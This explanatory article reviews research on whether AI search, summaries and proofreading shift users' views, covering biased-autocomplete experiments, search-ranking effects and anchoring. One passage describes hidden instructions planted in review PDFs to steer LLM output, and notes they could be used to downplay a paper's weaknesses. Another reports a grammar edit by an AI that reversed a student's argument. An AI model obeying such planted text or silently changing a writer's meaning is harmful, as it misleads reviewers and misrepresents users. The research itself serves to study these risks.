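# Do AI assistants used only for literature search, summaries and proofreading change what their users conclude?

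## What are "mechanical" uses of AI, and how could they influence anyone?

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most current writing assistants. Companies train them on very large collections of text, which enables them to write about almost any subject. Some people who would never let an LLM write for them or advise them on decisions still use one to find sources, summarise them and correct their prose. Mechanical use means using an AI for these tasks while intending to make every judgement oneself. People who use AI only in this way often assume that it doesn't affect their conclusions.

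The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) based a rule on much the same assumption. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nearly 18,000 researchers reviewed papers for the conference, some under a ban on LLMs and some under a more permissive policy. Reviewers under the permissive policy could use an LLM to help them understand a paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written. They could not use it to assess the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest points to raise.

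People can also use AI mechanically without quite choosing to. According to the AI-use statement in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026), the writers searched the literature mostly with familiar tools such as Google Scholar, which they say "now integrate AI". They also used chatbots on figures and proofs, but their only AI help with the text was a spelling and grammar checker.

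Suppose a researcher is writing a report on whether schools should ban phones. She asks an AI for ten papers, reads its summaries, writes her conclusion herself and has the AI proofread the report. She would sincerely say that the conclusion is her own. But the AI may have a lean, meaning that its output consistently favours one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it to. A lean could enter her work at three points.

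An AI tool can influence its users through the sources it selects. Suppose the research on phone bans splits evenly, but the tool returns seven papers that favour a ban and three that do not. A user could read all ten carefully without discovering that the selection is lopsided. Technical gaps in a search can also skew the results. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), which tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern, advises researchers to check whether some publishers' journals or older articles are missing. If the missing papers tend to reach different findings from the rest, the user gets a skewed picture of the research.

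A summary can also influence readers through what it keeps and stresses. Suppose a study found that a ban in only one city raised grades among weaker pupils and made no difference to the others. A two-sentence summary could keep the rise in grades and omit the rest without saying anything false. Psychologists call this framing, which means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis or tone.

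The risk in proofreading, the last of these uses, is that replacing words can change the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) gives a real example. A student's essay on self-driving cars argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for them. The researchers asked the model Claude Haiku for a grammar edit, with an expert's comments on the draft also in the prompt. The edited version reversed the student's premise, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" and said America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model asked to correct grammar may also change the meaning.

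The three uses also differ in timing. Our researcher sees the sources and summaries before she has made up her mind, and the proofreading edits afterwards. An edit might therefore change what her readers think she believes without changing her own beliefs.

### How common these uses are

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the usual starting point for what they use it for, sorted a sample of conversations by topic with an automated system. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of those asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or summarise existing text, according to a digest of the study by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. David Deming, one of the study's economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" use isn't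 just writing, and gave "cutting 1,000 words down to 800" as an example.

Newer figures come from OpenAI's release, for which a model classifies a million messages a month. Writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell from 34.1% in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Requests for information now make up about another fifth, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). About two in five messages therefore belong to categories that include mechanical use, but both categories include other uses too: "writing" covers editing, translation and summaries, but also fiction and personal letters. The number of writing requests may not have fallen, since far more people use ChatGPT than in 2024. The sample also excludes company accounts, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) probably understates business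 use.

Estimates of how many researchers use AI depend heavily on the question asked. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), a Springer Nature press release, reports that nearly half of the 10,480 researchers the publisher surveyed in March 2026 frequently use AI for gathering information and editing. Fewer use it for reviewing papers or deciding where to submit, which is roughly the line between mechanical use and judgement. Yet in *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), only 23% of some 3,800 researchers picked AI tools when asked how they typically discover research. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that 69% of 1,017 researchers used AI frequently or occasionally for any purpose, most typically for translation and summarising. One third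 of the respondents had never disclosed their AI use, though some may never have had to, because disclosure rules often exempt copy-editing.

Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in papers themselves, without relying on what people admit to. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 ordinary words that suddenly became more common after chatbots spread. The word "these" appeared in half of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend up to 2022 predicted a third. Combining many such words, they estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from that month show signs of LLM writing or editing. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. The method cannot distinguish polishing from drafting, and it assumes that human vocabulary would have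 followed its old trend. Still, AI wording seems to be most common in the section where scientists interpret their findings, and where removing a qualifier such as "perhaps" would matter most.

### From a leaning tool to a changed mind

For a tool to influence someone without their knowledge, four things have to be true together:

- The tool leans.
- The text shifts. A text shift is a difference in stance, emphasis or certainty between a source or draft and what the AI returns, where stance means the position a text expresses: for, against or neutral. (In a literature search, the thing that shifts is the reading list.)
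- The person's attitude shifts. An attitude shift is a change in what a person believes or favours, and researchers measure it by asking the person, not by reading their text.
- The person does not notice.

Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

Start with a tool that leans. A model that favours phone bans when someone asks for its opinion may still summarise a study of phone bans faithfully. Users can also make up for a tool's preferences. Suppose that an AI search favours famous papers. It does not follow that its users cite more of them, and *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who took up LLMs for drafting cited more varied work, including books and younger, less-cited documents. (Those scientists may have been more adventurous readers to begin with.)

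A change in what someone writes also doesn't prove that their opinion changed. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. The essays don't show whether the heavy users came to believe that the question has no answer. These users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, which suggests that at least some of them did not fully identify with the text.

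Someone whose attitude does shift may also know what caused it. In the survey that Kim and colleagues ran after the ICML reviews, one reviewer admitted to having perhaps sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Such influence is worrying in a reviewer, but this reviewer was aware of it.

### Where a lean comes from

A model's default lean is the side it favours when nobody has told it to take one; some papers call this latent bias. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for one by having three models from three companies revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. When the students revised their own drafts, the meaning changed a little and in many directions. The models changed it more, and all in much the same direction, which the researchers interpreted as a shift towards supporting the cars. Nobody had asked the models for a shift in style or argument. Some of the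 shared change may be in style, since the researchers' measure turns each essay into a list of numbers that reflects both its wording and its argument.

An instructed lean, or prompting bias, comes from telling the model which side to favour. A company could do this in the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, which users do not normally see. Experimenters also do it so that they can choose a direction in advance and then check whether people's views moved that way. Their results show what a slanted tool can do to people, but not how far ordinary tools slant.

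Third parties can also bias a model's output by putting text where the model will read it. The ICML organisers used a harmless version of this method to catch reviewers who broke the ban on LLMs. They hid machine-readable instructions in the PDFs, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban were flagged. Those phrases had no bearing on the merits of the papers, but someone could use the same method to tell a model to play down a paper's weaknesses, though a given model might not follow the instruction.

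### Reading an experiment

Suppose we want to know whether AI summaries make people more favourable to phone bans. People who use such summaries probably already differ from people who don't, in age, occupation and perhaps how they feel about phones, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead us. An experimenter can deal with this by randomly assigning people either to get the AI summaries or to join a control group that does the same task without them. Differences between the people then tend to even out, and any remaining gap in their views is probably due to the summaries.

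Here is an invented example. Two hundred people take part, 100 in each group. Afterwards everyone rates their support for a ban from 0 to 100. The summary group averages 56 and the control group 52, and individual scores in both groups have a spread (a standard deviation) of 20. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (56 − 52) / 20 = 0.2

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the summary group would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference would be too small to notice in any one person, but the total effect across millions of readers could be substantial.

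Chance alone could also produce a gap of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, is about −1.5 to 9.5. Since it includes zero, this experiment has not shown that the summaries had any effect. With 400 people in each group, the interval would shrink to about 1 to 7. It also helps if researchers preregister the experiment, filing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

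The essay study randomly assigned access to an LLM, but participants chose how much to use it, so random assignment doesn't protect comparisons based on how much they used it. About half of those with access wrote most or all of the essay themselves, using the LLM at most for information or advice, and their essays resembled the control group's. That is encouraging for mechanical users, but people with firm views may have been less inclined to hand over the writing. In that case, their firm views would explain the result, rather than their light use of the LLM.

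Kim and colleagues report a far larger experiment. Of the 16,877 ICML papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to reviewers who had to work without LLMs. Reviews under the permissive policy were longer, averaging 3,633 characters against 3,383 (d = 0.26). Scores and acceptance rates hardly differed, at 3.32 against 3.31 on a six-point scale (|d| = 0.02) and 26.5% against 27.0%.

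This should give mechanical users some reassurance, but the comparison is between two policies, not between using LLMs and abstaining. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it forbade. If the LLMs made reviewers kinder to some papers and harsher on others, the two effects could also cancel out in the average. To detect a change of mind, an experimenter has to know which way the tool pushes people's views and has to ask them what they think.

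## Does writing with an opinionated assistant change what people think?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) instructed a writing assistant to favor a particular view, then surveyed the people who had written with it. Their experiment was the first to show that an assistant that only offers to finish people's sentences can change their opinions as well as their writing.

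### A biased autocomplete

The team asked 1,506 adults in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an autocomplete that continued their text in grey at the cursor about a second and a half after they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or ignore it. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early LLM made by OpenAI. For about half of the assisted writers, the team gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the others, why it is bad.

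In trials with a single instruction, GPT-3 tended to agree with writers who argued firmly for one side, so the researchers added a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. With the reminder, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts, sentence by sentence. Unaided writers were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Compared with unaided writers, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The researchers also gave each post an overall score, and each assisted group's average differed from the unaided group's by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5).

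Convenience probably explains some of this effect, because people who finished quickly wrote the posts that leaned furthest toward the model's view. But people who spent four to six minutes writing about five sentences still showed a difference of d = 0.34. Most participants didn't let the model write the whole post for them, either. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's suggestions, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

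To see whether attitudes had shifted along with the texts, the researchers later surveyed everyone on whether social media is, overall, good for society. Among unaided writers, 35% said it is, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by about as much (d = 0.19). People's stated opinions moved less than half as far as their posts did, so judging the writers by their posts would overestimate how much their minds had changed.

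Most participants did not report noticing that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of participants whose existing view they supported and to 30% of those whose view they opposed. About a third of participants who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who disagreed.

These answers need careful interpretation. The survey asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and a person might well call one-sided suggestions reasonable. An average shift of d = 0.2 could also come from a minority of people changing their answer, in which case many of those who denied any influence were right.

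The experiment had two important limitations. The unaided writers saw no arguments, so the assisted writers may simply have been persuaded by reading one-sided arguments, as they might have been by a newspaper column. The experiment also covered only one topic, social media, which the researchers chose partly because they thought people's views on it were not too entrenched.

### Does it matter that people are writing?

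Four of the five researchers also worked on a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. It is a replication, but not an independent one, because the two research teams overlap.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some used a GPT-3.5 autocomplete instructed to favour the tests, and others read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on several subjects, most of them included to disguise the study's focus on standardised tests.

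Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who had used the autocomplete ended up closer to its side than unaided writers, by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would not be unusual on such a scale, Cohen's d would be nearly 0.4. That would be a larger shift than the one in 2023, but still well short of reversing people's views.

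The autocomplete also changed people's views more than the list did, so reading one-sided arguments cannot explain all of its effect. However, people saw the list all at once before writing, while the autocomplete's suggestions kept arriving as they wrote and continued their own sentences. Any of these differences might explain why the autocomplete had a larger effect.

About 30% of the people with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This suggests that turning down suggestions is not a reliable way to avoid their influence. The evidence is weaker than the main result because people decided for themselves whether to accept suggestions, but this would more likely hide a shift than create one. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing here were probably more likely than the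 others to dislike standardised tests.

In the second experiment, the researchers addressed this problem by asking the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's views changed. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began with "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of unaided writers did not change. The 2023 result is therefore hard to attribute to something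 specific to social media.

Again, few people noticed the assistant's influence. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them.

The researchers expected a warning to help, because similar messages have worked against misinformation. They told some participants before the writing that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards, but attitudes still shifted. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Neither message came close to removing the shift, although the study could have missed a slight reduction because its 1,097 participants were divided among several groups.

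### How an ignored suggestion can still matter

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason why a suggestion could influence someone who rejected it. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each person's session to them, pausing to ask what they had been thinking.

Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say, and they switched from composing to judging the suggestion. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Many then accepted a suggestion as long as they didn't disagree with it, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring that they would have said it themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others disagreed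 with a suggestion and wrote a reply to it, so it still determined what they wrote about.

The team also went back to 1,291 of the writing sessions from 2023 and sorted the suggestions and posts into topics, such as bullying or keeping in touch with family. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person would write about it by 3.97. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, seeing a suggestion still multiplied the odds by 1.65. If 20% of writers would have mentioned bullying anyway, an odds ratio of 1.65 would raise that to about 29%, and one of 3.97 to about 50%.

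These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because an autocomplete continues what is already on the page. Someone who was going to write about bullying anyway would have received suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this weakness, and in that comparison, people with the critical assistant still devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did.

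### Why might writing change the writer's mind?

Psychologists knew long before LLMs that people who argue for a position often move towards it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the 2026 study's lead author, gave Dolan three possible explanations.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash, such as "fracking is dangerous" and "I have just written that fracking is safe". The essay is already written, so the opinion is easier to change. If this explanation is right, people who initially disagreed with what they wrote should change their opinions most, because they have the most to reconcile. People who feel they had no choice about what to write should change less, since they can blame the task. People who wrote nothing against their own views should not change at all.

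Self-perception theory explains attitude change without assuming discomfort. It holds that people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, as an outsider would. Someone might reason, "I wrote four sentences in favour of genetically modified crops, so I suppose I'm in favour of them." On this account, people with weak or unformed views should shift most, and the shift should be smaller if they attribute the sentences to the AI rather than to themselves.

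The biased scanning explanation is that people who have just spent five minutes with the arguments for one side recall those arguments most easily when they take the survey. Their views could then shift even if they accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, provided that they had thought about them. The effect should fade as people forget the arguments, and a few minutes spent thinking about the other side should undo much of it.

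The shift among people who refused every suggestion may not favour biased scanning over dissonance or self-perception. Bhat and colleagues' analysis implies that refusers also wrote about the suggested topics in their own words. If they did, their essays may have leaned towards the assistant's view too, and all three explanations would apply to them. The weaker effect of the fixed list doesn't show which explanation is right either. Readers of the list probably put less of it into their own essays, which would weaken dissonance and self-perception, but they probably also spent less time thinking about the arguments, which would weaken biased scanning.

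To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change one factor at a time, for example by varying how free people feel to write what they like or asking half of them for counterarguments before the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed its experiments to identify the mechanism.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a relevant experiment that did not involve AI. In 39 laboratories, 4,898 people wrote essays. Some argued against their own view after being reminded that they were free to decline, some argued against it with little sense of choice, and others wrote a neutral essay. People who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay, but how much choice they had made no significant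 difference.

This is hard to reconcile with cognitive dissonance, which predicts that free choice should matter a great deal. It is also hard to reconcile with self-perception, because what people write under orders tells them little about their own opinions. Biased scanning fits best, since an argument comes to mind just as easily whether or not the person chose to write it.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a reasonable reply from defenders of dissonance theory. People who were supposed to feel they had little choice rated their freedom at the middle of the scale, so they may have felt some dissonance too. A reanalysis by other researchers found that people who had argued against their own view changed more if they felt freer. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people with strong convictions may both feel less free when writing such an essay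 and be harder to move, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. This dispute is about why writing changes attitudes. Results from dozens of laboratories with no stake in AI now support the claim that it does, at least for a while.

### Do these results apply to summaries and proofreading?

The findings of the autocomplete experiments apply only in part to assistants used for literature search, summaries and proofreading. In the experiments, the researchers made the assistant favor one side, and it helped people while they were composing. In these other uses, any lean is usually the assistant's default, and the help comes before or after the writing.

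An assistant's default lean will usually be weaker than one set by instructions. GPT-3 also tended to go along with writers who expressed firm views, which suggests that an ordinary autocomplete might often reinforce what people already think instead of pulling everyone the same way. However, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, their participants used the assistant only once, while real users return to the same tools repeatedly.

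Some evidence suggests that a model can shift people's values without being told to take a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model put more weight on personal goals, especially those such as achievement and status, relative to tradition and concern for others (d = 0.37 to 0.51).

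All three models moved people in the same direction, as we would expect if the models shared a default lean. But nobody in the experiment discussed the dilemma with another person, so any conversation about it might have had the same effect. A ten-minute conversation also gives a model far more opportunity to influence someone than a spelling check does.

The shift had almost disappeared when the participants filled in the questionnaire again after one more dilemma, this time without AI. The median session took less than half an hour. The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes only shortly after the writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they had caused was probably transient. Longer effects are possible. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two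 weeks, while neutral chats made no difference.

A researcher who reads AI summaries of studies on phone bans and then writes her conclusion alone is most like the people who read a list of arguments before writing about standardised tests. The list changed people's views less than the autocomplete did. But she may be less guarded than they were, because she takes a summary to be a neutral account of what a study found, whereas a list of arguments for testing is recognisably a case for one side.

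Proofreading resembles these experiments even less. By the time a writer asks for it, she has already worked out her argument without suggestions from the AI. If biased scanning is the mechanism, there is little reason to expect a grammar check to change her mind, since the arguments she has been rehearsing are her own. An effect through self-perception is more plausible. If the AI strengthens one of her claims and she later rereads it as her own, she might conclude that she had been that sure all along.

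That would happen only if she let the edit stand, and people often do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI wrote a paragraph for them from a rating, some notes or a full draft. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. The paragraphs may usually have been accurate, but people who edit so little would also leave many inaccurate ones uncorrected.

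Naaman told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the idea is his. This sounds sensible given the interviews with writers who lost their train of thought, but neither autocomplete study compared early help with late help.

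## Does what people see first shape what they conclude?

Researchers studied how the order of sources affects opinions well before LLMs were common, because search engines already ranked sources. A list of search results contains no argument itself, but people mostly read it from the top.

### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether the order of search results can change how people would vote (later included in Epstein's testimony to the US Senate; Epstein, 2023). They built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Independent raters had judged how strongly each page favoured either candidate. One group of participants saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse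 order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone had up to 15 minutes to open any of the pages, which were listed on five screens of six results each.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area, who knew almost nothing about either candidate. They read two short biographies, said whom they would vote for, searched, and then answered again. Epstein and Robertson measured "vote manipulation power", the percentage by which the number of people choosing the favoured candidate grew. In the first experiment, Gillard's votes in the group with the pro-Gillard order rose from 8 to 22, and Abbott's votes in the group with the pro-Abbott order rose from 23 to 24. Together, the favoured candidates went from 31 votes to 46:

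(46 − 31) / 31 = 48.4%

A quarter of the people who saw a slanted order showed signs of having noticed. For the second experiment, the researchers disguised the slant by swapping the results in 4th and 27th place, so that the first screen included one page favoring the other side. The shift was 63.3%, and 15% showed signs of noticing. When the researchers swapped the 3rd and 28th results instead, the shift was 36.7%, and nobody showed signs of noticing. In an experiment with the same disguise and 2,100 Americans recruited online, the shift was 37.1%, and 8.6% showed signs of noticing. The counts of people who noticed may be too low, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them.

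In the large online experiment, 70% of people who saw the pro-Gillard order chose Gillard after the search, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of people who saw the pro-Abbott order. All three groups had access to the same pages.

### How much do the election results tell us?

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig argues that Epstein and Robertson's measure makes the effect look much bigger than it is. It gave a shift of 37.1%, but of the 1,400 people who saw a slanted order in the online experiment, 260 more chose the favoured candidate after searching than before, which is 19%. Epstein has also said that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans, the subgroup with the largest shift among the many examined, and Zweig points out that checking enough small subgroups will produce a few striking results by chance.

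Another objection is that people who have only just heard of two foreign politicians know little about them beyond what they read in the experiment. Epstein and Robertson tried to answer this with their fifth experiment, on 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election. These voters already knew the three main candidates well, and the shift fell to 10.6%. The experiment also had no neutral control group. Zweig calculated that only 2% to 4% of all participants moved, depending on the candidate. An effect of that size could still decide a close election, but it is far smaller than the effect on people who were new to the subject.

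Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that many voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates, and that the researchers assumed the effect was equally strong for every undecided voter. These objections weaken Epstein's predictions about elections more than his experiments. A researcher using an AI to find papers is closer to the situation in the experiments, because she is deliberately looking for information and may not yet have a firm view.

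The original experiments also involved only one search each, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might not last. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later study that used the same measure, the shift grew from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. This suggests that repetition strengthens the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts.

The critics' point about competing sources is harder to answer. Outside the laboratory, people also read newspapers and talk to friends, and these sources may contradict the search results. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* covers a different situation, in which people meet similarly biased content on several platforms. The Indian experiment is more relevant because it took place during a real campaign, and its small effect suggests that competing information or prior knowledge protects people to some extent.

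The follow-up most relevant to users of AI research tools is probably *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), which tested topics unrelated to elections. Epstein and Li recruited 1,137 Americans with no strong views on their assigned topic, which was artificial intelligence, fracking, or whether people are born gay. The number of people holding the opinion the search results favoured grew by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. On the first two topics, the average opinion in each group that saw slanted results ended up roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation from the control group's. These differences are similar to, or a little larger than, the shifts in the autocomplete experiments.

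### Is it the order, or what people read?

The order of a list could influence someone in two ways. People might read only the top few pages and miss the other side's case, or they might read both sides but give more weight to whatever came first. Reading the whole list avoids only the first problem.

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that the first explanation matters. The study gave 3,600 people search results about the 2015 British election. Without any alert, voting preferences shifted by 39.0% towards the candidate the rankings favoured. A banner naming that candidate cut the shift to 22.1%, and a banner plus a label on each result cut it to 13.8%. Only results that alternated between the candidates prevented the shift altogether.

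People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower results, especially from the 16th on, where the pages switched to favouring the other candidate. This may be why the labels helped, while warnings did not help people writing with a biased autocomplete. Searchers who learn that the list is slanted can look further down for pages favouring the other side, but an autocomplete doesn't give its users other pages to read.

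In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to test the effect of order by itself. They showed ten search results on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist, to 364 people with mild opinions. Each list had five results for and five against. One group saw the two sides mixed together, another saw a partly sorted list, and the third saw all five results from one side first. People's opinions changed by about the same amount in all three groups. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of order over an effect by about nine to one.

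But this test could easily have missed an effect, because the researchers measured how far people moved but not in which direction. Suppose that searching normally makes some people more favourable to zoos and others less. A slanted list could push everyone slightly towards zoos without changing the average distance they moved. When the researchers looked at direction, people who saw all the supporting pages first had become more favourable by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, while those who saw all the opposing pages first had become less favourable by 0.17 points. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

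People in this study opened 2.3 pages on average. More than half opened the first result, while about 15% opened the sixth. When all the supporting pages came first, they made up 74% of the pages people opened, compared with 32% when they came last. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, the order made no detectable difference.

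So order probably matters mainly because it affects what people read. But nobody randomly assigned people to read particular pages, and 77 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of order itself.

People with strong opinions seem harder to persuade. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested biased rankings on 203 people with strong views and found no convincing effect on their attitudes. Rieger, Kulane and Gadiraju found that attitude change depended on the strength of people's initial attitudes and on their confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits existing beliefs, but not on which search system they used.

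### Anchoring

The order of results matters partly because people skip the lower ones, but research on anchoring suggests that it might also influence a researcher who reads everything. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or statement on later judgement, even when people have every opportunity to think again.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65, even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel and had nothing to do with the question.

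Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Other psychologists think that considering whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind facts that would fit a high number. This resembles the biased scanning explanation for why writing changes opinions, in which people also judge by whichever considerations come to mind most easily.

The classic form of anchoring has replicated better than many famous results in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced large effects, with Cohen's d above 1. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found that such numbers had little or no effect on price estimates. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on people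 considering the first number as a possible answer. A reader who takes an AI summary seriously does something similar.

Expertise does not reliably prevent anchoring. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five. Manipulated asking prices have also influenced estate agents' valuations, though the agents largely denied it.

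The dice experiment was small, and real courts have safeguards it left out. Requarth thinks scientists may also be better at resisting anchors in their own field, but points out that nobody had yet followed scientists using AI in their own work to find out.

### LLM suggestions as anchors

Researchers who work with interviews or survey answers often sort passages into categories, which is called annotation or coding. An LLM can suggest a category for each passage, and a person then checks it. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people now check AI suggestions this way in tasks ranging from training self-driving cars to detecting misinformation. Because the person still makes every final decision, annotation is a useful test of the idea behind mechanical use.

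In an early study, *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi and colleagues asked analysts to list the topics in a set of texts. Analysts who had seen an LLM's list produced different lists from those who had not.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a much larger, preregistered experiment in which 410 people labeled quotations from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccination in New York. Some worked without help. Others saw an LLM's suggested labels next to the quotation or already highlighted, and were free to choose differently. Those who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, which significantly changed how often the group as a whole used each label.

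They were also more confident in their answers than people who had worked alone, but no faster. This suggests they didn't accept the suggestions just to save time, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful each set of suggestions was, which may have offset any time saved. They did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation either.

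The suggestions may have improved some of the labels. These were subjective judgements with more than one reasonable answer, and the LLM may have pointed out themes that people would have missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, people labelled texts for what they revealed about the speaker. For many labels, people working through large batches found only about half of the cases that an expert review later identified, and the LLM found some of the ones they missed.

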